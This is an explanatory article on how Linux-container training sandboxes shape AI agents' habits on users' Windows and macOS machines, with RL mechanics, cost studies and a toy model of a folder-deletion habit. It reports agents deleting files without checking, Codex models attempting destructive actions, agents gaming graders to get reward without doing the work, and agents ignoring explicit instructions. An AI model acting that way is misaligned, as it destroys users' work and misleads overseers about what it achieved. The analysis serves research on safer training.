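# How the Design of Training Sandboxes Shapes What AI Agents Do on Users' Computers

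## Training sandboxes and users' computers

An AI agent is a language model that issues a command or a mouse click, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next action. Agents now write software, manage files and operate ordinary programs, often on their users' computers. Much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and an algorithm makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely.

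Those attempts take place on isolated practice computers called training sandboxes. Most publicly described sandboxes are stripped-down Linux systems with no screen, no owner and no files that anyone needs. Most of the agent's eventual users work in graphical programs on Windows or macOS, with files they may not have backed up. An agent could therefore bring habits that suited the sandbox to a user's machine, such as typing Linux commands at a Windows prompt or deleting a folder to get a clean start. Whether this happens, and how much of agents' behaviour it explains, depends first on how the two kinds of machine differ.

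A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the commands it writes, and returns the results. The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) distinguishes the harness from three other layers. The terminal is the channel through which text goes in and out, the shell is the program that interprets commands, and the runtime is the set of files, processes and permissions in which commands take effect. All four layers influence the agent's behaviour, as does the model. The survey cites a benchmark, WildClawBench, on which changing only the harness changed the score by 18 points, so an agent's habit in a product may come from the harness and have little to do with training.

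### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models in a set-up simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The training software first starts a sandbox and loads the files and folders the task needs, and perhaps a running process or a copy of a code repository. The model then receives a request like one a person might give an assistant, such as to compute checksums for some files. It does not receive the exact file contents and end states that the tests will later check.

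The model then works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and a single command. The sandbox runs the command and returns its output and whether it succeeded. The harness puts this text where a person's next message would normally go in the conversation. Files and running processes persist between commands. The attempt ends when the model declares the task done or reaches a limit, which Gandhi and colleagues set at 16 turns during training.

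Next, the training software runs the hidden tests inside the sandbox. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Individual commands are not scored, so a clumsy or destructive step does not lower the reward as long as the tests still pass.

The reward then changes the model. Write π(a | h) for the probability that the model produces output a after the history h of everything it has read and done so far. This function is the policy, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Gandhi and colleagues collected 16 rollouts of each task and updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO computes a ratio for each piece of output:

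r = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

It also estimates an advantage A, which is positive where things went better than expected and negative where they went worse. Training raises the average of this quantity:

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) × A )

The clip function keeps r between the two limits. Output with a positive advantage becomes more probable and output with a negative advantage becomes less probable, but the algorithm gains nothing by raising a probability more than 28% or lowering it more than 20% before it collects new attempts.

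Finally, many training systems create a fresh environment for every rollout (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026, *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). They reset or discard it afterwards so that one attempt cannot contaminate the next or distort its score. As a result, the agent never has to deal with damage it caused in an earlier rollout.

### Containers, virtual machines and shells

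Most sandboxes of this kind are containers. A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and isolates it from other programs, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A Linux server can therefore run Windows in a virtual machine but not in a container.

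Containers are lightweight because they share a kernel. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists fast start-up and efficient resource use among their advantages over full virtual machines. Developers save a container's starting state as an image and can launch any number of identical copies from it. To run many containers, they typically use Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across a cluster of servers, limits the resources each can use, and shuts down those that exceed their time limit.

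Training containers normally run without a display, and the agent works through a shell, usually bash on Linux and PowerShell on Windows. The two shells have different names for many commands and different ways of writing options and file paths. Bash also passes plain text from one command to the next, while PowerShell passes structured objects. A line written for one shell will often fail in the other. macOS comes with zsh, which is closely related to bash, so what an agent learned on Linux carries over better to a Mac than to Windows.

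*Endless Terminals* used an even narrower interface. Its instructions told the model to give one command per turn and to choose options that avoid prompts for input. This ruled out the text editor vim and the process monitor htop, which work in a terminal but are controlled by keypresses while they run.

### Why training runs on Linux containers

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Google's tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* describes training loops that must run thousands of untrusted scripts in parallel, traditionally with a fresh container for each task. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a sandbox service that runs on shared Kubernetes clusters, reports that the service has created millions of sandboxes in production training. Small delays add up at that volume. Graviet and colleagues calculate that over a million rollouts, one extra second per rollout adds 278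 hours of machine time, and an extra tenth of a second per action adds 4,167 hours if each rollout has 150 actions.

Their July 2026 comparison measured how much of this delay comes from the type of machine. They ran the same workloads in single containers, a hosted sandbox service, containers under Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. They used a fixed sequence of commands instead of a model-driven agent, and matched software, resource limits and region as far as they could. The lightest workload was one minimal command. The middle one inspected code in a preloaded copy of attrs, a Python library. The heaviest downloaded a version of attrs with a known bug, read the code, applied a patch and ran the tests. They repeated each combination of workload and machine type 100 times.

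Cold-start latency, the wait between requesting a new machine and being able to run a first command on it, varied by a factor of up to 110. The hosted sandbox was fastest, followed by the single container, Kubernetes, and virtual machines. The gap was that large only on the lightest workload. On the heaviest, the virtual machine took about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox. Over a rollout of 150 actions, the slowest of the four took 42.5 seconds and the fastest 23.4, excluding the model's response time. Over a million rollouts, the difference adds up to 5,316 machine-hours, or a little over five hours on a thousand machines running in parallel.

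All five authors work at Daytona, a company that sells hosted sandboxes, and a hosted sandbox came first. Daytona's own figures from a related test complicate the ranking. A bug-fixing run of 50 actions reportedly took 12.9 seconds on its service, 20.1 on Kubernetes, 30.5 on EC2 (Amazon's rented virtual machines) and 161.5 on Fargate (Amazon's managed container service). The run was about five times as fast on EC2 as on Fargate, so how a provider schedules and manages its machines can evidently matter more than whether they are containers.

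Researchers also disagree about how much sandbox speed limits training. *NitroBox*, which presents a faster sandbox, attributes an important share of rollout time to creating, running and resetting containers. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, the agent's own work took up most of each trial. Set-up and scoring added little time on average, though the slowest cases took much longer. *Sandman* tested preparing sandboxes ahead of time. Grading started sooner, but the system had to reserve more processor time, and the paired runs did not establish a lasting speed-up in training. Start-up time is therefore a good reason to use containers for short tasks, but a weaker one for the long tasks that leading agents increasingly do. Graviet and colleagues used only typed commands, so their cost figures don't cover a Windows machine with a working desktop, which would need more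 memory and a way to send screen images to the model.

Reproducibility is one of two other reasons that probably matter more as tasks get longer. For the reward to reflect the agent's choices, every attempt has to begin from the same state, and the state of a real computer changes over time. Li and colleagues give this as a reason to train in simulated environments, along with cost, safety and privacy. It also explains why sandboxes are often cut off from the internet. *LEGO-RL* reports that agents took shortcuts that exposed grading information, and that failures of the environment made the reward independent of what the agent did. In response, it restricts the network through a component that the agent cannot modify, hides the repository's history while the agent works, and stores everything the tests need inside the image.

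The other reason is automatic scoring. A command line returns text and exit codes, which a language model can read directly and a test script can check. In a graphical program, the agent has to infer the program's state largely from the layout of the screen, and the test writer often has to do the same. Bin and colleagues observe that research on terminal agents is most concentrated in software engineering because code repositories come with tests and build systems that show whether the work succeeded. But an audit they cite found that agents could obtain the reward without doing the work on 16% of tasks across five terminal benchmarks.

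### What public training environments contain

*Endless Terminals* shows unusually clearly what an agent may practise on, because a program generated the whole collection of tasks. A language model wrote each task from a randomly drawn category, difficulty level and scenario, such as an engineer debugging logs. It then wrote a container definition and tests for the finished work. To remove broken tasks, the researchers had o3, an OpenAI model, attempt each one 16 times, and kept those it solved at least once. About half the tasks were dropped. The remaining 3,255 cover file operations (the largest group), log management, data and text processing, scripting, compression and databases. Each has a solution, and none lets the agent ask the person in the scenario a question.

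Training on these tasks improved performance, especially on similar tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on unseen tasks from the same generator, and from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks written by people. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much harder, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure how narrowly the model learned, but it fits the general expectation that agents improve most on the kind of work they practised.

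Other public environments focus mostly on repairing code. SWE-Gym consists of 2,438 Python tasks built from issues that users reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site. In their survey, Bin and colleagues found that the recorded attempts available for training are concentrated on successful work in code repositories. Developers commonly filter out failed attempts, which removes examples of botched installations, wrong diagnoses and efforts to undo damage. Unsafe intermediate actions are also scarce in these collections. They count respect for permissions and limits on deletion among the basic competences of a terminal agent, but also among the least systematically addressed. An agent can learn such restraint only if training makes authorization and side effects visible, which a test that checks only the finished files does not do.

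The evidence above comes from published research. The laboratories behind the most widely used agents disclose little about their own training mix, including what share of rollouts runs in Linux containers, on Windows or on a graphical desktop. *Sandman* shows that containers are used in production training as well as academic projects, but one service is little evidence of overall proportions, and some developers have built desktop virtual machines for training. Using the make-up of published sandboxes to explain a commercial agent's behaviour therefore relies partly on the assumption that private training resembles public training.

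### What users have

The most quoted figures for operating system share come from StatCounter, an analytics company that counts page views on more than a million websites. BornCity's *Operating system/Windows share (End of September 2025)* (2025) reports StatCounter's worldwide desktop shares for September 2025 as 72.3% for Windows, about 12% for Apple's system (which StatCounter splits into "OS X" and "macOS") and 3.17% for Linux.

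Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) reported 56.55% for Windows and 4.39% for Linux in June 2026, but StatCounter later corrected its data for that month, according to Windows Latest (2026). Page-view counts can be misleading because they include bots, many of which run on Linux. Windows Latest therefore used data from Cloudflare, an internet-services company that tries to separate human visitors from automated ones. Among likely human desktop visitors in North America, Windows had about 65%, macOS 28% and Linux 4.7% over roughly the three months to August 2026. With bots included, Linux averaged 16%. PurePC's *Windows 11 wciąż liderem* (2026) reported that StatCounter's data for October 2026 again put Windows 11 first, with macOS and Linux far behind.

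Software developers, who were among the first to use agents heavily, use a different mix of operating systems. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, which had more than 65,000 respondents, 47.6% used Windows for professional work, 31.8% macOS and 27.7% Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, according to figures compiled by the website Command Linux. The shares overlap because many developers use more than one system. They may also have changed by the time of Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), two editions later. Still, a coding agent is much more likely to find familiar commands on a developer's machine than on an office worker's.

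The operating system is only one difference, and for developers it may be among the less important. A programmer's Ubuntu laptop accepts the commands that an agent practised in its sandbox, but it also holds unsaved work, passwords and the only copy of some photographs. Some products run the agent in a cloud container instead of on the user's machine. An agent that works directly on someone's computer encounters most of what the table's right-hand column lists. The left-hand column describes the typical public sandbox, but some sandboxes allow internet access, and some include a simulated user, a program that plays the part of a person.

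| | Typical training sandbox | Typical user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux, usually with bash | Windows for most people, then macOS; Linux for a small minority, larger among developers |
| Display | None; the agent types commands and reads text | A screen with graphical programs open |
| Persistence | Changes last until the rollout ends | Changes last until someone reverses them |
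| Ownership of files | No owner; the files are generated or copied for the task | The user, an employer or a client, sometimes with no backup |
| Other people present | Usually nobody | The user, and often colleagues who share files and accounts |
| Network access | Often restricted, with the necessary software stored in advance | Usually open, with the user signed in to email, shops and work systems |
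| Cost of a mistake | A reward of 0, or nothing if the tests miss it | Lost work, exposed data, money spent, harm to other people |

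## What counts as a habit learned from a sandbox

An agent that types a Linux command on a Windows laptop may well have learned to do so in its training sandbox. But a model that had never practised in a sandbox could make the same mistake, and so could one whose instructions pointed it to the wrong shell. To attribute the mistake to the sandbox, we need to know which actions the sandbox made possible, which of them the agent came to prefer, and whether that preference explains what happened on the laptop.

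### Affordances and habits

The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, uses the word "affordance", which he coined, for what an environment offers an animal, good or bad. A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting. Knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult, so the affordance depends on the animal as well as the surface. It does not depend on what the animal wants at the moment. A postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has none to send. Animals can also misperceive an affordance, as people do when they walk into a closed glass door.

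*What can I do here?* (2020) brought Gibson's idea of affordances into reinforcement learning and kept his point that an affordance depends on both the environment and the agent. Writers on AI safety emphasize the environment more. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* defines affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. It distinguishes them from capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists internet access and the ability to run code as examples of affordances, and treats permissions as a further limit on how a system may use them. In these terms, a PowerShell prompt is an affordance, skill in PowerShell is a capability, and a tendency to use bash is a propensity.

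A habit is a propensity to take one action by default when several would work and the agent hasn't been told which to use. Let S(h) be the set of actions that would advance the task after history h, where h contains no instruction that chooses among them. The agent has a habit of doing a if, across many such histories, its probability of doing a, π(a | h), is much higher than the probability of the alternatives in S(h). Gibson uses the word in the same sense when he remarks that people in some cultures have the habit of sitting, while others kneel or squat.

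Calling the habit *learned from a sandbox* also means that the default would have been weaker or different if the sandbox had lacked some feature, with training otherwise the same. The habit causes problems when the agent carries it to a machine where a no longer belongs to S(h). For example, an agent on Linux can run two commands in a row by joining them with &&, putting a semicolon between them, or sending them one at a time, but && produces an error in the version of PowerShell that comes with Windows.

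*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of such a habit. The model went through reinforcement learning in an environment that always answered one tool call before the next. Its scores on two groups of benchmark tasks that require several calls in a single message then fell from 69.5% and 80.0% to 0.5%, while its score on simple Python calls rose from 86.8% to 94.5%. In 95 of 96 cases that the developers examined, the model made the missing call on its next turn, so it could still make both calls but had learned to make them one at a time.

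### Four things that resemble a habit

That second turn distinguishes a habit from an inability. An agent that cannot write PowerShell will fail again when it retries, and also when someone asks it directly for the PowerShell version.

An agent can disobey only if it has been given an instruction. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. A habit can cause disobedience, but the researchers labelled only 2.4% of episodes as cases where the agent's default overrode what the developer had asked for. For 36.5%, they could say only that the agent had failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

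An agent with a mistaken belief acts sensibly for the situation it thinks it is in. If it mistakes a user's laptop for a test machine, it may delete files because it thinks nobody needs them, even if it has no general tendency to delete files. Beliefs are hard to identify from behaviour alone. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training a model to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be seeking reward, it may have inferred that the user wants them too, or the training may have made them more salient. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI sets the grader's preference against another party's, so that the explanations predict different choices.

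The harness can produce the same behaviour without any learning. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models six sets of tools that offered much the same abilities in different forms, and collected 11,700 attempts at coding tasks. Success rates stayed broadly similar, but the agents worked differently. For example, agents that wrote Python code instead of making separate tool calls took 41.6% fewer steps.

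This last distinction is blurred in practice, because the harness is often part of the training sandbox. Simon Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company trains its Codex coding models with their harness. According to Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, those models had few tools in training and learned to search, read and edit files through the shell. Cursor renamed its own tools to resemble shell commands and told the model to prefer them to the shell. A Codex model's behaviour in Cursor therefore reflects both a habit learned in OpenAI's harness and Cursor's attempt to correct it. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) adapts the harness while the model trains. Removing the resulting tools at deployment lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points.

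### One wrong command, five explanations

Tang and colleagues reproduce an episode that shows how hard the sorting can be. A developer asked an agent to deploy the latest code to production, and the agent began by joining two commands with &&. The developer pasted back an error message that && was not a valid separator in this version. The agent replied that PowerShell does not support && and that it would run the commands separately.

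| Explanation | Why the agent typed && | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It joins commands this way by default | The mistake recurs in new sessions, even when the prompt mentions Windows, and stops when the prompt rules out && |
| Inability | It does not know PowerShell's syntax | The second attempt fails too |
| Disobedience | It ignored an instruction to use PowerShell syntax | The instruction appears earlier in the conversation or prompt |
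| Mistaken belief | It took the machine for a Linux test container | Its file paths and other choices also suit Linux, and a clear statement of where it is prevents the mistake |
| Harness effect | The prompt or a tool with the name "bash" pointed it to Linux syntax | Other models make the same mistake in that harness, and this one stops when the tool's name changes |

The agent's quick correction makes inability a very unlikely explanation. The agent also didn't disobey an instruction, unless the harness's prompt contained one that the log omits. Tang and colleagues classified the episode as a default overriding an explicit constraint, but the turns they print contain no such constraint.

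Habit, belief and the harness remain as possible explanations. Believing that the machine is a test would not be enough, since a test can run on Windows; the agent would also have to expect Linux. It may also have had no view on the matter and never checked. Telling the agent at the start that the shell is PowerShell would help distinguish habit from belief. If it still typed &&, that would point to habit, but if it stopped, the result would be ambiguous, because a reminder can override a weak habit as well as correct a belief. Nobody can rule out the harness without seeing the full prompt.

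### The argument and its weak points

The case for blaming sandboxes in general has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training sandboxes share certain features, such as Linux, bash and files that nobody owns.
2. Training rewards actions that suit those features, and so creates a preference for them.
3. The preference persists when the features change.
4. Users' machines differ in those features.
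5. So agents will sometimes act unsuitably on users' machines.

Premise 1 rests on published sandboxes, and private ones may be more varied. OpenAI, for example, has put simulated users into some of its training. Product design can weaken premise 4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the cloud version of Codex works in an isolated container, and people who run Codex on Windows can use Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Linux environment inside Windows. Bash is the right default in both environments, although the project files still belong to someone.

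Pretraining is a more serious rival explanation to Premise 2. Models learn from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, and much of what people write about command lines uses bash, so an agent could favour && without ever having trained in a sandbox. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning often selects among behaviours a model already has. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of mathematics data in different formats. Reinforcement learning then amplified one format at the expense of the others, and doubling the amount of one dataset in pretraining could change which format it amplified. *ParaVT* (2026) compares two vision models under reinforcement learning. One called tools in 14.4% of its rollouts, while the other made no calls in 520 training steps.

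The premise survives this objection in a narrower form. Pretraining may supply the options and the starting odds, while the sandbox determines which option earns reward. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model with dedicated tools for its tasks cut its use of the general-purpose shell from 22.6% to 13.9% of tool calls during reinforcement learning. So training can reduce shell use when another tool works better. *PRIOR* (2026) likewise found that models tend to lose patterns of tool use that align poorly with success. A sandbox with only bash would not weaken a model's preference for bash in this way.

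One objection to premise 3 is that a capable model might learn a conditional rule, such as using bash on Linux and PowerShell on Windows. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports something similar in a controlled setting. The model learned to match each problem to the style of reasoning that suited it, and reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen one style because the training set contained more problems of one type. A model that had learned this way would switch shells when it saw a Windows prompt. But it would need practice on both kinds of problem to learn the match, and an agent trained only on Linux has not had that practice.

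*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) offers some support for persistence. It compared four fine-tuned open models with their base models under four harnesses. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B solved 49.7% of bug-fixing tasks in the harness it had trained with and 20.4% in a minimal one, while its base model ranged only from 27.6% to 14.0%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning installed the dependence on the harness, but that conclusion depends on measuring the drops in percentage points. The other base model, Qwen3-32B, lost a larger share of its score between its best and worst harness (29.0% to 8.0%) than its fine-tuned version, SERA-32B, did (54.2% to 26.4%). All four fine-tuned models also beat their base models in the minimal harness. The fine-tuned models had learned from recorded attempts, not by reinforcement learning.

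Even if all four premises hold, unsuitable actions may do little damage. The && mistake took one exchange with the developer to correct. Tang and colleagues judged that the only harm in 90.5% of their episodes was lost effort and trust, and that 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But the && command produced an error message, which prompted the correction. A command that deletes the wrong folder runs without an error, so nothing prompts the agent to correct it. The argument therefore matters more for deletion than for syntax, even if the habit behind each is equally strong.

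### What each kind of evidence can prove

An incident is the weakest evidence because it shows that a behaviour occurs, but seldom why. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of their episodes, and when two researchers labelled causes independently, they agreed only 65% of the time. Incident counts can also mislead. This study included only problems that developers complained about, so it left out cases where an agent fixed its own command before anyone objected.

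Running the same model in two environments can show that its surroundings affect its behaviour, if little else changes. Xu and colleagues came close to this by keeping the tools' abilities nearly constant. Comparisons of operating systems are usually less controlled. In *OS-Bench* (2026), every model did worse on Windows tasks than with its best Linux harness, but the tasks and harnesses differed too. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the model learned its preference from the sandbox or from pretraining text.

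Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Tracking a behaviour across checkpoints shows when it changed, which helps determine whether the model learned it from a sandbox. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that answered questions about images used tools about 20% of the time early in reinforcement learning and about 2% by step 80, while its accuracy rose. Pretraining alone cannot explain this drop, because it happened after pretraining ended.

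OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) used the same method on a verbal habit. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Training applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it didn't. This directly supports premise 3, though for a habit of speech rather than action. OpenAI would not have identified the cause from checkpoints alone, since many things change together during training, so it also had to compare how its rewards scored answers with and without the creatures.

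The best evidence that a habit came from a sandbox comes from changing the environment and training the same model again. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained a model with and without a tool for zooming in on parts of an image, using the same training budget, and then tested both versions in the same way. The version trained without the tool almost stopped calling it. Because both versions had the same pretraining, the difference came from the training that followed.

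OpenAI's work on GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to the behaviour that worries users, but less conclusive. The company noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. It added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and added instructions to the harness. An improvement after these changes shows that developers can reduce the behaviour, but not that the absence of users from earlier sandboxes caused it, because the reward and the instructions changed too. For the shell, a cleaner experiment would train two copies of one checkpoint, one in bash and the other in PowerShell, with equivalent tasks and the same reward, then test both copies on a machine with both shells.

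## How reinforcement learning turns a fixed feature into a default

Suppose an agent in a sandbox finds a leftover folder in the way of its task. It can delete the folder without looking (action A) or inspect the contents first (action B). The agent usually finishes the task either way, but inspecting takes extra turns, so it sometimes runs out of time. Say A earns the reward in 80% of attempts and B in 76%. These figures are made up for a toy model, which illustrates how such a small difference can determine what an agent does nearly every time.

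### One folder, two actions

Let the agent choose A with probability

p = σ(θ + w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter θ (theta) is the agent's general leaning towards A. The feature x equals 1 on a user's machine and 0 in every sandbox, and w sets how much x changes that leaning. An agent with w = 0 behaves the same in both settings, while one with a strongly negative w becomes careful when it sees signs of an owner.

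In training x is always 0, so p = σ(θ), and the expected reward is

J = 0.80p + 0.76(1 − p) = 0.76 + 0.04p

Reinforcement learning moves each parameter in the direction that raises J. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), which gives

dJ/dθ = 0.04 · p(1 − p)

This gradient is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so θ keeps rising. An agent that starts undecided, with θ = 0 and p = 0.50, has a gradient of 0.01. With a step size of 10, which affects only how fast θ rises, the first update adds 0.1 to θ. After 10 updates p is 0.72, after 20 it is 0.84, and after 50 it is about 0.94, with θ at 2.70. Over the same 50 updates the average reward rises only from 0.78 to just under 0.80, so a developer who watched only the reward curve would see almost no change.

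The gradient for w is

dJ/dw = x · 0.04 · p(1 − p) = 0

because x is 0 in every rollout. However long training lasts, w stays where pretraining left it, and the agent's conduct on a user's machine depends on that leftover value. If w = 0, the habit carries over whole and the agent deletes the folder unseen 94% of the time. If w = −4, the probability is σ(2.70 − 4), or about 0.21.

The second figure is much higher than it was before the sandbox training, when the agent with w = −4 would have deleted a user's folder unseen only 1.8% of the time. Training multiplied the odds of A by about 15 on both kinds of machine, because θ affects the odds on both. Caution from pretraining makes A less likely on users' machines, but it doesn't stop the habit from spreading to them.

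Suppose that in 5% of real cases the folder holds work worth as much as 20 finished tasks, and that A destroys it. Each deletion then loses the equivalent of one finished task on average, so A is worth 0.80 − 1 = −0.20 on a user's machine. B is still worth 0.76 if inspection always saves the work.

| Agent | Chance of A in the sandbox | Chance of A on a user's machine | Average value on a user's machine |
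|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| w = 0, after 50 updates | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.14 |
| w = −4, before training | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| w = −4, after 50 updates | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

A preference that gains 0.04 per task in the sandbox loses 0.96 per task outside it, 24 times as much. With w = 0, training leaves the user worse off than having no agent. Deleting without looking first would be the better policy only if it destroyed such work in fewer than 1 in 500 cases. How often agents actually delete things people need is a separate empirical question.

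### Where real training departs from the toy

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so it can't use the true gap of 0.04 directly. With eight attempts of each kind, chance alone would typically shift the measured gap by about 0.2, five times its true size. It takes well over a thousand attempts to distinguish a gap this small from noise, and the worse action can score higher early on by chance.

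Language models do show the runaway pattern, and occasionally a less accurate answer format wins. In one run of *Echo Chamber*, a small mathematics model started training with 28% of its answers in one format and 62% in that format's main competitor. The first format, which was more accurate, took over almost completely within a single pass through the training questions. In the run with twice as much data in the second format, that format won, and the model finished with a lower score. The best-performing format won in most of the paper's runs.

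Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far a preference can grow. In *Echo Chamber*, a tenfold stronger penalty preserved some answers in a second format. In the toy model, p stops rising once θ has grown by 0.04/β, where β is the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.01 would let p climb to 0.98, and a weight of 0.04 would hold it at 0.73. This suggests that the penalty restrains a habit only when its weight is about as large as the habit's advantage in reward.

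The toy model closely resembles one published in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained small agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Their model of these choices is also logistic. Its gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p), and each update changes the agent's values only in a direction determined by the training target's features. With 57 settings shared across 298 agents, the model predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried. A version fitted only to agents trained on one target also predicted the behaviour of agents trained on two.

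Brown and Young found that values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked, much as w persists in the toy model. But they also found that training on one feature sometimes changed the value an agent put on another, which they call feature confusion. This can't happen in the toy model, because "user's machine" is a separate switch. A real network may represent a user's folder and a sandbox folder with many of the same internal features. If so, w would change even though x never does, and nobody could predict the direction. Brown and Young also used only tiny maze agents of a single design and ran each training sequence only once.

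### Equal scores, different conduct

Training in the sandbox is underspecified because any value of w earns the same reward. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the training domain. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Here, w is the extra unknown, since the sandbox gives information about θ but none about w.

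They retrained the same model many times, changing only the random seed. Fifty image classifiers all scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of these models gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed on a fifth type that was not in the training data.

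D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the bad pattern produces the best training score. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The folder case has both problems. Deleting a folder without looking inside scores better in the sandbox, so every well-trained copy of the agent should acquire that preference. The underspecification is that training does not determine what each copy does with a user's folder, so copies could differ.

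This suggests a test, but it is expensive because a developer would have to repeat pretraining as well. Copies that start from one pretrained model share most of whatever w it has. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed at both stages.

Counting deletions during training would not show what rule the agent has learned. In *Select and Improve*, some models matched their reasoning style to the problem, and they used one style about as often as the training problems called for it, even when that was 90% of the time. Likewise, an agent that deletes 94% of sandbox folders may have learned to delete only when nobody needs the contents. As long as every rollout takes place in a sandbox, that rule produces the same actions as deleting regardless of need.

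### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers first demonstrated the resulting failure in video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

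They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent remains capable but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on. For this to happen, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some substitute goal must correlate with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. A large collection of terminal tasks could meet both conditions, since "finish the task" and "finish the task without destroying anything of value" require the same actions in a sandbox.

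Another of their games more closely resembles the case of the folder. Agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and this scarcity made collecting keys worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing.

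Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level taught agents to find it everywhere. The toy model has a similar threshold. With w = 0, θ would begin to fall if slightly more than 4% of rollouts had x = 1 and a reward that counted the lost work. Other tasks needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Randomising sandboxes might therefore help, but we can't infer from CoinRun's 2% how much randomising would be enough.

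The comparison with CoinRun is also imperfect. An agent that misses the coin earns no reward, so the failure shows up in its score, whereas one that deletes a folder without looking inside it has usually finished the job and, in the toy figures, done no harm 95% of the time. This counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the intended goal included keeping the user's files safe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation, but it doesn't give a rate.

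### What a language model brings with it

The CoinRun agents learned everything they knew about coins from the game. A language model has already read a lot about backups, lost work and people who regret running a deletion command, so its w for a user's folder is probably negative before any sandbox training begins. It is harder to say whether w stays negative during that training.

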